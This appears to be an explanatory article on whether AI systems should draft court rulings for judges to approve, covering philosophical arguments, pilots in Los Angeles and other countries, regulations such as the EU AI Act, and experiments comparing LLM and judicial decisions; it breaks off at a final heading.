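# Should AI draft judicial decisions for judges to approve?

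## What does it mean for AI to draft a decision that a judge approves?

In AI drafting of judicial decisions, an artificial intelligence system writes a court's ruling, including the result and the reasons for it, for a judge to read and adopt. These systems are large language models (LLMs), which developers train on text and which produce text in reply to instructions. An LLM that receives the papers of a lawsuit can produce what looks like a finished ruling within minutes. This AI draft has no legal force until the judge approves it, which means adopting it as the court's decision, with or without changes. Some courts are already trying out such tools. Whether they should depends partly on how well the tools work, but much of the disagreement would remain even if they worked very well.

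### What a judge does in a case

Adjudication means settling a dispute by finding the facts, applying the law to them and giving a binding, reasoned decision. A judge first hears the parties, in a courtroom or through the papers they file. They usually disagree about what happened, so the judge has to find the facts by deciding which witnesses to believe and what the documents prove. In some countries, a jury does this in some cases. The judge then works out what the law requires. Often a statute gives a plain answer, but earlier rulings may conflict, or the answer may depend on how a word like "reasonable" is interpreted. The judge applies the law to the facts and chooses a remedy, such as a sum of money or a timetable for where a child spends the holidays. Finally, the judge gives reasons, so that the losing side can learn why it lost and a higher court can check the work, and signs an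 order that officials will enforce.

These stages overlap. A judge writing the reasons for a decision sometimes finds that they can't justify the result they intended, and changes it. Letting AI write the reasons can therefore mean letting it make part of the decision, depending on when the judge hands over the writing.

### How much of it the AI does

There are roughly four degrees of involvement, from least to most:

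1. Summary and research. The AI system condenses the file, builds a timeline or looks up earlier rulings, and the judge does the rest. This is not quite neutral help, since a summary leaves things out and the judge may never go back for them.
2. Judge-first drafting. The judge reaches a result, and the AI then writes it up.
3. AI-first drafting. The AI proposes result and reasons before the judge has reached a view. The judge approves the draft, edits it or throws it away.
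4. AI decision with no judge. The system's ruling binds the parties as it stands, and a judge looks at the case only if someone appeals.

Most of the argument is about AI-first drafting. Under judge-first drafting, a person decides the case before the software writes anything. With no judge at all, a machine is openly deciding, and anyone who favours that arrangement has to defend it as such. It is harder to say who decides under AI-first drafting. The judge signs the ruling and is free to refuse it, but nobody can tell from the signature whether the judge spent a day rereading the evidence or ninety seconds on the draft, and a first suggestion tends to pull later judgements towards it. AI-first drafting also saves more than judge-first drafting because the judge no longer has to work through the case from scratch, which is also the source of the worry.

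The philosopher James Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, distinguished a narrow sense of making a decision, selecting a course of action, from a broad sense that includes the investigating and weighing beforehand. Picking a card in a card trick is a decision only in the narrow sense. A judge who signs an AI draft always decides in the narrow sense. How far the judge also decides in the broad sense depends on what the judge does between opening the draft and signing it.

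Defenders of AI drafting tend to assume that the judge still has a substantial role. In *AI-Judicial Simulation*, Akdemir, Lim and colleagues describe a "simulated judgments" model in which LLMs contribute to the opinion while the judge keeps responsibility for the outcome and "ultimate epistemic control", the last word on what to believe about the case. That definition is clear enough, but no definition can settle whether a judge who starts from a finished draft really has such control.

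### A late flight and a move abroad

Two invented cases show how different the same procedure can be.

In the flight case, a passenger lands five hours late. Suppose the law gives passengers a fixed 400 euros for any delay over three hours, unless the airline proves that something outside its control caused it. The airline blames a thunderstorm. The passenger replies that the storm had long passed and the plane was waiting for a crew. Nobody testifies, and the court has a booking, a weather record, the airline's log and two short letters.

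Under AI-first drafting, the system processes these papers, compares the times, and drafts a two-page decision ordering the airline to pay. The storm ended at 14:10, and the log lists the aircraft as "awaiting crew" from 14:30 until the evening. The judge opens the file with this draft on top. Checking it means comparing a few entries in two documents, which takes perhaps ten minutes. But the crew was late because the same storm had held up its previous flight, and whether a knock-on delay like this counts as outside the airline's control is a question of law. The draft gives that question a single sentence, so a judge who reads quickly could miss that there was anything to decide.

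The relocation case concerns an eight-year-old girl whose parents have separated. She lives with her mother and sees her father every other weekend and on Wednesday evenings. The mother has a job offer in another country, where her parents live, and asks the court to let her take the girl. The father objects. The judge must do what is best for the child. The statute lists factors to consider, such as her ties to each parent, her schooling and her own wishes, but does not specify how much each should count. Both parents testify at the two-day hearing, and so does a social worker who has talked with the girl.

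Here the transcript and the reports go into the system overnight, and in the morning the judge has a thirty-page draft with a page reference for every finding. It treats the mother as a truthful witness who will keep up the girl's contact with her father, and it allows the move, with long holidays at the father's home and video calls twice a week. The judge, who was in the room, may remember how long the mother hesitated when the father's lawyer asked about some visits she had cancelled in the spring, but the transcript shows only her six-word answer. The page references are not much use for checking whether she will do what she promised. The judge has to ask that, and also whether the move would still have seemed right without thirty fluent pages in its favour, since an equally good draft could have refused permission on the same evidence.

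Moor calls this the difference between clear and fuzzy standards. Under clear standards, each decision is plainly correct or incorrect, so a good record is enough to show competence, as it is for a bettor who keeps picking winners. Under fuzzy standards, it is hard to say which decisions were correct, so assessing competence depends more on the justifications, as it does with a professor's grading. The flight case is near the clear end, apart from its one legal trap, and the relocation case is well toward the fuzzy end. Moor classed judicial decisions in general as fuzzy, which seems too broad for cases like the flight one.

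### "Can" and "should"

Whether a computer can do a judge's work and whether it should are different questions, and people were already debating the difference in the 1970s. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had written a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements back into questions. He was dismayed when some psychiatrists saw it as the beginnings of automated therapy, and he wrote *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) partly to protest that idea. In the book he describes an exchange with John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, who had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer.

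McCarthy's question is about whether computers can do what judges do. If everything a judge knows can go into a machine, no obstacle in principle seems to remain. Weizenbaum refused to argue on those terms and, in the passage that Moor quotes, called the very asking of the question "a monstrous obscenity". He granted that computers can make judicial decisions and may even get some right, but he argued that they "ought not be given such tasks" because they would decide "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

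The longer extract in Berry (2024), *Judging Computation*, combines two arguments. The first is that the machine's grounds are "always and necessarily" unacceptable, whatever it learns. The second, a few lines later, is that we have no way "now" of making computers wise, so we ought not "now" to give them tasks that demand wisdom. If someone built a wise machine, only the first argument would still apply. That argument needs an account of what is wrong with the machine's grounds even when its answers are right.

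Weizenbaum (1976) supplied some of that account in *A Response to John McCarthy*, written after McCarthy reviewed the book. He put no upper bound on how intelligent a computer might become, but argued that it would learn about the world through experience unlike any human being's, so its intelligence would stay alien to a certain range of human affairs. McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, answered that people who cannot see, hear or speak still arrive at a view of the world surprisingly like everyone else's. This shows that understanding can survive the loss of a great deal of ordinary experience. But it is a weaker counterexample than McCarthy needed, because those people still have human bodies, grow up among other humans and know that they will die, all of which Weizenbaum thought a computer must lack.

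He had another worry, which doesn't depend on how much the machine understands. In the same response, he wrote that automated therapy would lead patients to see themselves as mere objects, so he could not see how it would "cure" anyone. A father who learns that software worked out where his daughter should live might feel something similar, even if the result is sensible.

Moor thought Weizenbaum had confused being an outsider with being incompetent. A foreign doctor may treat a community's illnesses better than anyone who belongs to it. Moor also noted that "bases" could mean either the computer's internal workings or the justifications it offers, and that Weizenbaum had not shown either to be unacceptable in every case. But Moor did not conclude that a competent computer should decide. He distinguished the ability to make decisions from the power to make them. Many people may be able to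 make a president's decisions, but only the president has the authority. For Moor, whether to give a computer such power depended on whether doing so would better serve human goals in the particular situation. He ruled out only letting computers decide our basic goals and values and the priorities among them. The relocation case comes close to that limit, because someone has to weigh a girl's life with her father against her mother's prospects, and it is not obvious whether doing so applies priorities the law has already fixed or sets them.

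In *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?*, the legal scholar Anthony D'Amato (1977) assumed that computers could replace judges so that he could ask whether they should. He supposed that legal theorists had found a method that answers every legal question, even the hardest, and that a computer using it would give the same decision every time on the same facts. He then asked what society would gain or lose by letting the computer replace judges.

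For the machine he imagined, researchers would code the facts of past cases together with who won, and the computer would run a multiple regression, a statistical method for estimating how an outcome varies with many factors at once. For a new case it would print a number. A positive number meant the plaintiff won, a negative number meant the defendant won, and a number close to zero meant existing law was evenly divided. People still had to find the facts. The machine gave no reasons, so the question of whether a machine's reasons can count as a court's reasons hardly came up. An LLM draft, by contrast, contains both findings and reasons.

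D'Amato wanted to begin with procedural disputes, such as which court may hear a case or which state's law governs it. They cost the parties a great deal, and he thought mistakes there would shock nobody. He did not want to start with small claims, because they mostly depend on disputed facts. Technology has changed that part of the argument, since a system that can process the airline's log makes the flight case an obvious candidate.

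D'Amato brought the judge back for one kind of question. Courts sometimes refuse to apply another state's law because it offends their own state's public policy, and he regarded this as a matter of weight that no list of facts could capture. So the computer would make the initial determination and a judge would second-guess it, which is very nearly AI-first drafting. He guessed that reviewing courts would adopt guidelines on when they may overrule the computer, and that the policy check might disappear altogether if it caused more uncertainty than it was worth. He counted this as progress towards predictable law, but an opponent would say he had described the gradual disappearance of human review.

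He did list drawbacks. Precedent would stop developing, because the computer could only repeat what earlier judges had done. People might feel dehumanised if machines moved beyond procedure to the substance of disputes, and a machine without empathy might produce bizarre results. The benefits he listed were savings of time and money, and indifference to a litigant's race, wealth or manners. He thought that most people would prefer a cheap and prompt decision to a right one on procedural questions, but that a defendant on trial for their life would prefer the right one.

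### If the drafts are good

Some objections to AI drafting apply only to bad drafts, such as those with invented precedents or muddled facts. To focus on the ethical question, we can follow D'Amato and assume that the AI is competent. Here that means the findings in its draft fit the evidence, its account of the law is correct, and a good judge could have reached the same result for the reasons given. It will still sometimes be wrong, as good judges are. How close real systems come to this standard has to be tested. Akdemir and colleagues ask which of the usual concerns set genuine limits to AI-assisted adjudication and which could be addressed by better oversight and institutional design. At least three kinds of objection could still apply under this assumption of competence.

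One question is about the reasons a decision gives. The father in the relocation case reads that his bond with his daughter "weighs heavily" but does not prevail. It may be that nobody weighed it, and that the judge found the sentence convincing. Perhaps that is enough, since he can test the written argument and appeal against it, or perhaps a court owes him reasons that someone actually had.

The objection about authority would hold even if the draft's reasons were faultless. A retired judge who reads the flight file at home may work out exactly what the airline owes, but that conclusion would not oblige the airline to pay. A court's decision binds people because of who makes it and by what right, and an AI draft, however good, has no more authority than the retired judge's conclusion. Defenders of AI-first drafting reply that the sitting judge's approval gives the draft that authority.

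The remaining objection is that this reply relies heavily on the judge's approval, which may be worth little. Suppose the judge in the flight case signs a correct draft without opening the log. The airline pays what it should, but the ruling is in the name of a judge who never looked at the evidence, and neither side can find that out.

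## Where do judges use AI drafts, and what do the rules allow?

Few judges so far report using AI to draft rulings, and those who use AI mostly use it for research. The best figures come from the US federal courts. In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) picked 502 judges at random from a list of 1,738. The sample included bankruptcy, trial and appeal judges in proportion to their numbers, but no Supreme Court justices. They were sent a short survey in December 2025, and 112 judges replied.

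Newspapers reported that more than 60 per cent of these judges had used AI in their work. This is a broad measure, because it counts any judge who reported using at least one of twelve listed products, even "rarely". The products ranged from ChatGPT to the AI search in the legal database Westlaw. About 22 per cent of the judges used one every week or every day. When a later question asked what they used AI for, 51 per cent ticked "I don't use AI in my work", including fifteen judges who had just reported using one of the listed products, three of them weekly. Jaitley and colleagues attribute this inconsistency to oversight, or to how seldom the judges used the tools. Some judges may also not think of a database search as AI.

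Few judges in the survey reported drafting with AI. Of the 110 who answered the question about purposes, 30 per cent used AI for legal research, but only two used it to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions, and three used it to edit them. Two ticked "make decisions" and five ticked "inform decisions". The survey did not cover whether the two judges who drafted with AI had already reached a result, so we can't tell whether they practise judge-first or AI-first drafting.

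The true numbers are probably higher. The survey is a year old, fewer than a quarter of the judges replied, and a judge may not want to admit using AI on a ruling. Law clerks, the young lawyers who assist American judges, also do much of the drafting. Judges reported more AI use by their staff than by themselves, and some didn't know what their staff did. About a fifth of the judges formally prohibited AI in their chambers, a third permitted it, and roughly a quarter had no official policy.

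### Judges who say they decide first

Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas and a co-author of the survey, is one of the few judges who have publicly described how they use AI. Wu (2026) reported in *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* that he uploads the filings to an AI tool before a hearing and gets back a timeline that could take a law clerk an hour to prepare. He may also ask it for questions to put to a lawyer or for weak points in the plaintiff's argument. In areas of law he knows well, he sometimes has AI write the ruling, but only "after deciding on his judgment".

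That is judge-first drafting, by a judge who is well placed to notice mistakes. But AI can still affect the result, because Rodriguez also uses it before he decides. In an age discrimination case, for example, he said he would upload all the evidence and ask the tool to pick out statements that appear discriminatory. If the tool misses one, he may never see it.

Christopher Patterson, the chief judge of a Florida trial court that is testing AI tools on both old and active cases, described a looser routine. He told Wu that a judge can take a draft and "plus it up" with relevant facts, more case law or findings. He and Rodriguez both said that they don't rely on AI to decide how to rule. Adding to a draft is how judges have long used templates for routine orders, but it is more worrying in a contested case. Findings are supposed to lead to the result, and those added to a finished draft may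 only support a result that was already there.

### Learned Hand in Los Angeles

The most closely reported test of AI drafting is in the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. It is the largest trial court in the United States, with nearly 600 judicial officers and about 1.2 million new cases a year. In February 2026 it began a pilot with Learned Hand, a company that makes AI tools only for courts. According to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026), about six civil judges got access to software that summarises motions and drafts tentative rulings, using samples of a judge's writing. A motion is a request for a ruling on one question within a case, such as whether to throw out a claim before trial.

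A judge or staff member uploads the papers for a motion, and the software returns an organised record, legal research, an analysis and a draft, with links back to the case file. It uses language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The company's announcement doesn't describe a step at which the judge enters a result before drafting begins. Since a tentative ruling contains a result, this looks like AI-first drafting, although a judge could decide before opening the draft.

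Tentative rulings offer some protection against mistakes in the draft, because the parties can read the ruling before the hearing and challenge it there. But in some California courts, a tentative ruling becomes final if neither side asks to be heard, and a party without a lawyer may not know how to ask.

In the announcement, the court's executive officer, David Slayton, said that generative AI "will not make judicial decisions" and that the court would explore it only for "administrative or research support". But the announcement also lists drafting among the tool's functions. Slayton later said that six judges and their research attorneys were mainly using it for research, summaries and help with tentative rulings, according to LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, a report by the news organisation CalMatters. The court evidently counts a draft ruling as support, which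 is reasonable if the judge treats the draft as something to work from, but less so if the judge tends to adopt it.

It is unclear whether the pilot affects anyone's case. A court spokesperson told CalMatters that the court tests the tool on motions that judges have already decided, separately from live cases. But the contract allows testing on live cases, and the announcement in March promised to help judges "as they prepare for and manage cases before them", which suggests live cases. The accounts could both be true if the six judges are producing practice rulings on old motions and the court is keeping the live-case clause for later. The spokesperson said that the court was months, if not years, from implementing such a tool. But the court refused to say whether plaintiffs know about tests on their cases, so outsiders cannot find out which account is right.

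Testing AI drafts on decided motions harms nobody and lets the court compare each draft with the judge's actual ruling. However, these tests don't show how a draft affects a judge who is still undecided, which is the main worry about AI-first drafting. To learn that, the court would need to use live cases, or give old ones to judges who don't know the outcomes.

Wu reported that the pilot will last a year and that the court limits it, for now, to certain civil motions. But the contract, worth about $314,000, includes a plan for testing the tool in the criminal, family and probate divisions, and it names two kinds of criminal motion. A motion to suppress asks the judge to exclude evidence, for instance because the police found it in an unlawful search. A motion for post-conviction relief asks the court to reopen the case of someone who has already been convicted. The county's chief prosecutor,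 Nathan Hochman, told CalMatters that he did not want to risk AI getting one of these motions wrong and sending an innocent person to prison or letting a guilty one off.

Some of the judges were also alarmed that the tool might be used for petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence that they believe racial bias has tainted. At a lunch in March, two judges who lead the court's criminal branch said that the tool could one day help with these petitions. One judge who attended told CalMatters that it would generate tentative decisions on whether a petition should go forward, and feared that courts would then "get stuck to that initial analysis". Slayton and Shlomo Klapper, the company's founder, denied any plan to do this. A spokesperson confirmed that the contract permits it, but said that no such work had begun. Samantha Jessner, a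 judge who is testing the tool and chairs a judicial committee on technology, had only recently learned that it could be used beyond civil cases.

The court will decide whether to expand the tool's use based on quarterly evaluations. It says it holds the tool to the standards it expects of law clerks and research attorneys, such as accurate research and sound analysis, but it has not explained in detail what the tool must achieve before it is used in criminal or family cases. Learned Hand says it tests for bias and accuracy, but it had published no results at the time of CalMatters' report. Klapper argues that a machine's bias can at least be measured, which he considers an advantage over human judges, though published measurements would make his argument stronger.

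Neighbouring Riverside County is running a more limited trial of the same product under a $10,000 agreement. Seven court attorneys who handle civil and probate cases use it mainly to draft research memos for judges, and the court's chief executive said that it does not draft tentative rulings. A memo affects the judge's view of a case, especially if it recommends a result, but somebody still has to write the ruling. In emails that CalMatters obtained, Klapper proposed starting with a common civil motion and expanding quickly. For criminal work, the court suggested the cases with the largest paper records, such as challenges to death sentences.

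### Drafting tools in other countries

Frankfurt's local court gets thousands of cases like the flight case every year because of the city's airport. In the early 2020s it tested Frauke, an IBM prototype. Frauke extracts details such as the length of the delay from the papers and suggests passages from the court's earlier judgments. The judge decides who wins and which passages fit. Frauke is closer to a well-organised set of templates than to an LLM that writes its own reasons, and a judge can check a familiar passage quickly. But a judge could still get the flight case wrong by picking the standard passage on missing crews without noticing why the crew was late.

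In 2023 Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, which runs the courts, announced a system to draft judgments in two common kinds of criminal case, drink-driving and assisting fraud. The latter often means letting a fraudster use one's bank account. The Judicial Yuan presented the drafts as an aid that judges could change. The announcement shows that "simple and repetitive" cases can include ones that end in a criminal conviction, though it is not evidence that Taiwanese judges now routinely sign such drafts. Even in these cases, it may be hard to tell from the papers whether someone who handed over a bank card knew what it was for.

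In 2022 the Estonian Ministry of Justice publicly denied that the country had a "robot judge" for small claims, a story that dates back to press reports in 2019 and appears in many articles. The ministry was looking at automating steps in the payment order procedure, in which a creditor applies for an order to pay and the debtor can object. Most of these debts are undisputed, and an objection takes the claim out of the fast procedure, so automating those steps is a much smaller change than having AI settle a dispute.

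Chinese courts have gone furthest in building AI into the whole process. In 2024 the Intermediate People's Court in Shenzhen began using an LLM-based system that assists judges from the filing of a case to the draft judgment. The judge reportedly enters a provisional conclusion, and the system then writes reasons for it. This is nominally judge-first drafting, but the judge may find the provisional conclusion harder to give up once several pages of good reasons support it.

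In Brazil, where the courts have tens of millions of pending cases, the Supreme Federal Court introduced a generative AI tool called MARIA in December 2024. It drafts the summary at the head of a decision and the account of the case so far, and leaves the ruling to the judge. England is also starting with preparatory work. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, the Ministry of Justice plans to test AI in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases, to analyse case material, do legal research and identify cases ready for trial.

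### Rules that protect the judge's reasoning

The strictest rules treat writing reasons as part of judging. In late 2024, the Supreme Court of New South Wales, in Australia, issued guidelines saying that its judges should not use generative AI to formulate reasons for judgment, to assess or analyse evidence in preparation for them, or even to edit or proofread a draft. This excludes both AI-first and judge-first drafting. The restriction makes sense if writing the reasons is a check on the result. The drawback is that judges have to give up this help even in very simple cases.

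In Brazil, Resolution 615, which the National Council of Justice adopted in March 2025, classifies uses of AI in the courts by risk. Using AI to help a judge write a ruling counts as low-risk if the judge supervises it, settles the final version and gives the instructions, including the decision on the merits. A system that reaches conclusions about how the law applies to the facts of a case counts as high-risk, which brings heavier duties of assessment and monitoring. So the resolution does not forbid courts from having AI draft a ruling before the judge has decided, but it makes drafting after the decision considerably easier. The idea seems to be that judges may delegate the wording of a decision, as many do with assistants, as long as they decide first. Judges may choose whether to mention AI in the ruling, but the court's internal system must record its use.

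Under principles on AI that China's Supreme People's Court adopted in December 2022, AI must not decide in place of a judge, its output is only for reference, and the judge remains responsible for the decision. Judges may also decline to use the system. These principles rule out decisions made without a judge, but they do not forbid AI from writing the first draft, since a draft can be "for reference" even if it proposes the result and the judge changes nothing.

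In December 2023, Canada's Federal Court pledged not to use AI, and automated decision-making tools in particular, to make its judgments and orders without first consulting the public. The pledge implies that judges should not decide alone whether to use these tools, even if the tools improve.

### European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not ban AI drafts either. It classifies as high-risk any systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to the facts. The high-risk category also covers similar tools in arbitration and other private dispute resolution, where one service already drafts awards for a human arbitrator to approve. It excludes purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from published judgments.

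The reason appears in recital 61, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act. Under the recital, AI may support judges' decision-making power but should not replace it, and the final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". This comes close to banning AI decisions without a judge, but a recital guides how a law is read and creates no duties of its own. Recital 61 also leaves open whether reading and signing a draft is enough to make a decision human-driven. Supporters and opponents of AI-first drafting disagree about that, though they can all agree that the final decision should be human-driven.

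Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people who use them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, and disregard or override it. Users must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This is a more realistic approach to approval than requiring only a signature. But a judge who is aware of automation bias can still give in to it, and Article 14 does not require the judge to form a view before opening the draft.

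An exemption in the Act roughly matches the distinction between judge-first and AI-first drafting. A system on the high-risk list can avoid being classed as high-risk if it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision, for example because it only improves work a person has already completed. A developer could argue that the exemption covers a tool that polishes a judge's finished decision, but could hardly argue that it covers one that proposes the result. The Act would still allow a tool that proposes results, but with more duties attached.

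Under one of those duties, courts and other users of a high-risk system that assists in decisions about people must tell those people it is in use. The father in the relocation case would at least learn that AI had helped with the decision, though not necessarily how much of the ruling it wrote. The duties for this kind of system were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the Parliament and the member states' governments both backed 2 December 2027 as the new date.

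Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that a national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The right is meant to prevent people from being treated merely as objects of a calculation, a concern close to Weizenbaum's worry about automated therapy.

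The article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a judge's approval of an AI draft seems to take the ruling outside it. European data protection authorities have tried to close this gap with guidance that human involvement counts only if it is meaningful and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to lend. By analogy, an AI draft that judges nearly always adopt might count as the decision, even if a judge signs it. The analogy has limits, because a draft gives reasons that a judge can examine, unlike a bare score. Enforcement would also be awkward, since the ordinary data protection authorities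 have no power to supervise courts' judicial work.

### Disclosure in California and discipline in New York

American rules mostly concern checking and accountability. California's Rule of Court 10.430 requires courts that allow generative AI to adopt a policy on its use. The rule covers court staff, and judges when they are not deciding cases. When judges are deciding cases, Standard 10.80 applies. It is advisory, and its recommendations include checking the output and considering whether to disclose the use of AI.

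LAist reported that the policies in Los Angeles and Riverside require disclosure only if generative AI wrote a document entirely. A judge who corrects only a date in a thirty-page AI draft would therefore have no duty under the policies to mention AI, and neither would a judge who rewrites half of it. The rationale is that a ruling belongs to the judge who adopts it, as it does when a law clerk writes the first version, which judges don't usually disclose either. Without disclosure, the losing side has no way of knowing what to ask about on appeal.

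New York State's courts instead control access to the tools. Staff may use only approved AI products, and only after a training course, according to Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026). In November 2026, State Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced a bill, S.10741, to add penalties. Judges elsewhere in the country had admitted to issuing orders with AI-generated errors, and Hinchey wanted New York to act before it had such cases.

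New York bill S.10741 makes it misconduct for a judge to knowingly or recklessly include, rely on or adopt fabricated legal authority in an official writing. Using AI is not misconduct in itself, so the headline of Post Journal's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026) overstates the bill, as the article makes clear. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bill Targets Judges Who Use Fabricated Legal Sources* (2026), a blog post that goes through the text, explains that the bill covers invented rulings and quotations as well as seriously false descriptions of real ones. The falsehood must also be material, meaning that it could affect the legal analysis, the outcome or a party's substantial rights. Small slips and good-faith readings of unsettled law do not count.

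The state's Commission on Judicial Conduct would investigate. It would have to consider how many fabrications there were, whether they changed the result, what checks or training the judge had relied on, and whether the judge corrected the mistake promptly. It could then impose sanctions or refer the case to the state Assembly for possible impeachment. The bill was in the Senate's Rules Committee in mid-November and is not law. Hinchey intends to push for it in the 2027 session.

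Discipline matters partly because a litigant has little chance of successfully suing the judge. Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order* (2026) reports that a court applied judicial immunity, which protects judges from lawsuits over their rulings, to a judge who had allegedly relied entirely on AI for an order. An appeals court can still correct the order, and a commission can discipline the judge.

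S.10741 would give judges a strong reason to look up every case that a draft cites, but no new reason to reread the evidence. It would not apply to the flight-case judge who never opened the log, as long as every citation was genuine.

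## When is AI good enough at deciding cases?

A court could test whether an AI system decides appeals as well as its judges do by giving both the same case and comparing the answers. If the answers differ, someone has to say which was right, and that depends partly on what one thinks judges are for. Posner and Saran (2026) ran into this problem in *Judge AI* when they gave an LLM a case that federal judges and law students had already decided in earlier experiments.

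### The war crimes appeal

Two legal scholars, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, had adapted the case from a real appeal at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied an allied army that committed atrocities against civilians, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes. The legal question on appeal was whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes, or only that he knew about them and that his help made a real difference.

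Spamann and Klöhn created four versions of the case by varying the defendant and the precedent. The defendant either deeply regretted the war's violence and had since helped to lead a reconciliation commission, or showed no remorse and publicly ridiculed the tribunal. Participants also received one of two real precedents. One held that specific direction was unnecessary, which favoured affirming the conviction, and the other held that it was necessary, which favoured reversing it. The defendant's character has no obvious bearing on whether specific direction is necessary, so someone who decided purely by law would respond to the precedent and ignore the defendant's character.

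In the first study, published in 2016, 31 US federal judges each had an hour to decide the case. They tended to respond to the man. In a follow-up published in 2024, 91 law students tended to respond to the precedent. Legal theorists would say the students behaved like formalists and the judges like realists. Formalism is the view that judges do or should decide by legal rules alone. Realism is the view that other considerations, such as fairness, policy or sympathy, shape their decisions, and many realists think this is often good.

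Posner and Saran ran each version 25 times on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024. It could not take in the whole file, since the trial judgment alone ran to about 164,000 words, so they had the model summarise the judgment and the precedent first. They report the gaps between the groups, from which these rates of affirming the conviction follow:

| Version of the case | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
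|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic defendant, precedent for affirming | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Unsympathetic defendant, precedent for affirming | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Sympathetic defendant, precedent for reversing | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Unsympathetic defendant, precedent for reversing | 72% | 88% | 61% |

GPT-4o and the judges differ most in the top row, where the precedent favours conviction and sympathy favours the defendant. GPT-4o affirmed the conviction every time, while most of the judges reversed it. Over all four versions, the precedent had a statistically significant effect on GPT-4o's decisions but the defendant's character did not, and the reverse was true for the judges.

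Even when the precedent favoured reversal, though, GPT-4o affirmed about three-quarters of the time, so it would be an exaggeration to say that it simply followed the law. Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards affirming, perhaps because appeal courts affirm most decisions and the training text reflects this. The precedent was also only persuasive, so even a strict formalist could have departed from it. The judges affirmed the remorseful man's conviction more often when the precedent favoured him than when it went against him, which neither formalism nor realism explains. This may be chance, because the 31 judges were spread over four versions, leaving about eight for each figure.

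Each decision also came with a paragraph of reasons. GPT-4o cited the precedent in 99 per cent of its paragraphs, and the judges did so in 61 per cent of theirs. No paragraph from any group mentioned sympathy. Three judges voted to reverse but gave reasons for affirming, which GPT-4o never did. But when Posner and Saran later repeated the 100 runs with the same settings, 24 came out differently. A court might accept a system that is steady on average, but each litigant's case would be run only once, so the outcome could depend on chance.

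### Telling the model to be less formal

Posner and Saran tried several ways to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they asked it to predict how 25 federal judges would vote, it forecast 17 or 18 votes to affirm in every version. When they told it that real judges often consider sympathy, it mentioned the defendant's reconciliation work but dismissed that work as irrelevant. It also stopped responding to the precedent, which brought its results closer to the judges' but for the wrong reason.

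Posner and Saran then gave GPT-4o *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, a 1949 article by Lon Fuller in which five fictional judges disagree about trapped cavers who killed and ate a companion. GPT-4o predicted that these judges would also split over the war crimes appeal. But when Posner and Saran told it to adopt each judge's philosophy, it affirmed every time. Its "realist" opinion used policy only to explain why the precedent was a good one. Asking it to imagine being a subject in a social science experiment made no difference.

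When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar, it followed precedent more closely and became sensitive to sympathy. They treat this as the one attempt that worked, but as they describe it, sympathy had the opposite of the expected effect, since the model agreed more often with the conviction when the defendant was remorseful.

They offer a plausible explanation for these failures. LLMs learn from judicial opinions and textbooks, which mostly describe judges as following rules, and judges seldom write down what else influenced them. If that is right, a court can't expect to get seasoned judgement from a drafting tool just by asking for it.

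### Newer models and a car accident

GPT-4o is now an old model, so its results are weak evidence about current ones. In the same paper, Posner and Saran repeated the appeal with other models and settings. Of the 14 combinations, 12 gave results closer to the students' than to the judges'. A few somewhat favored the remorseful defendant, including both settings of Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which could read the full documents, did not. Its rates of affirming differed from the judges' by about 60 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for GPT-4o.

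For a more ordinary case, Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, reused an experiment that Spamann had run with Daniel Klerman on 61 federal judges. A woman is terribly injured in a car driven by her friend, and a court values her pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law then capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska had no cap. The judges only had to decide which state's law applied. In some versions the court sat in Wyoming, which has a fixed rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. In others it sat in South Dakota, which has a looser standard that favors the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took that to mean the state where both people lived at the time. They also varied whether the woman or her friend was more sympathetic.

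OpenAI's GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each chose the correct state in all 200 runs. The judges chose it 52 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Sympathy had no significant effect on the models or the judges. Both models date from 2025, and there seems to be no published repeat with a 2026 model, though a newer model could not score higher on this test.

The judges' low score depends heavily on which answers count as correct. Of the 61 judges, 48 were given the South Dakota standard, and Posner and Saran doubt that it permits only one answer. One judge chose Kansas because the car rental, the accident and the long hospital stay were all there, which is at least a respectable argument. Under Wyoming's clear rule, 10 of 13 judges answered correctly. That sample is small, but the result suggests that a good part of the gap between judges and machines comes from cases in which the "error"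 is debatable.

### Did the models judge better or worse?

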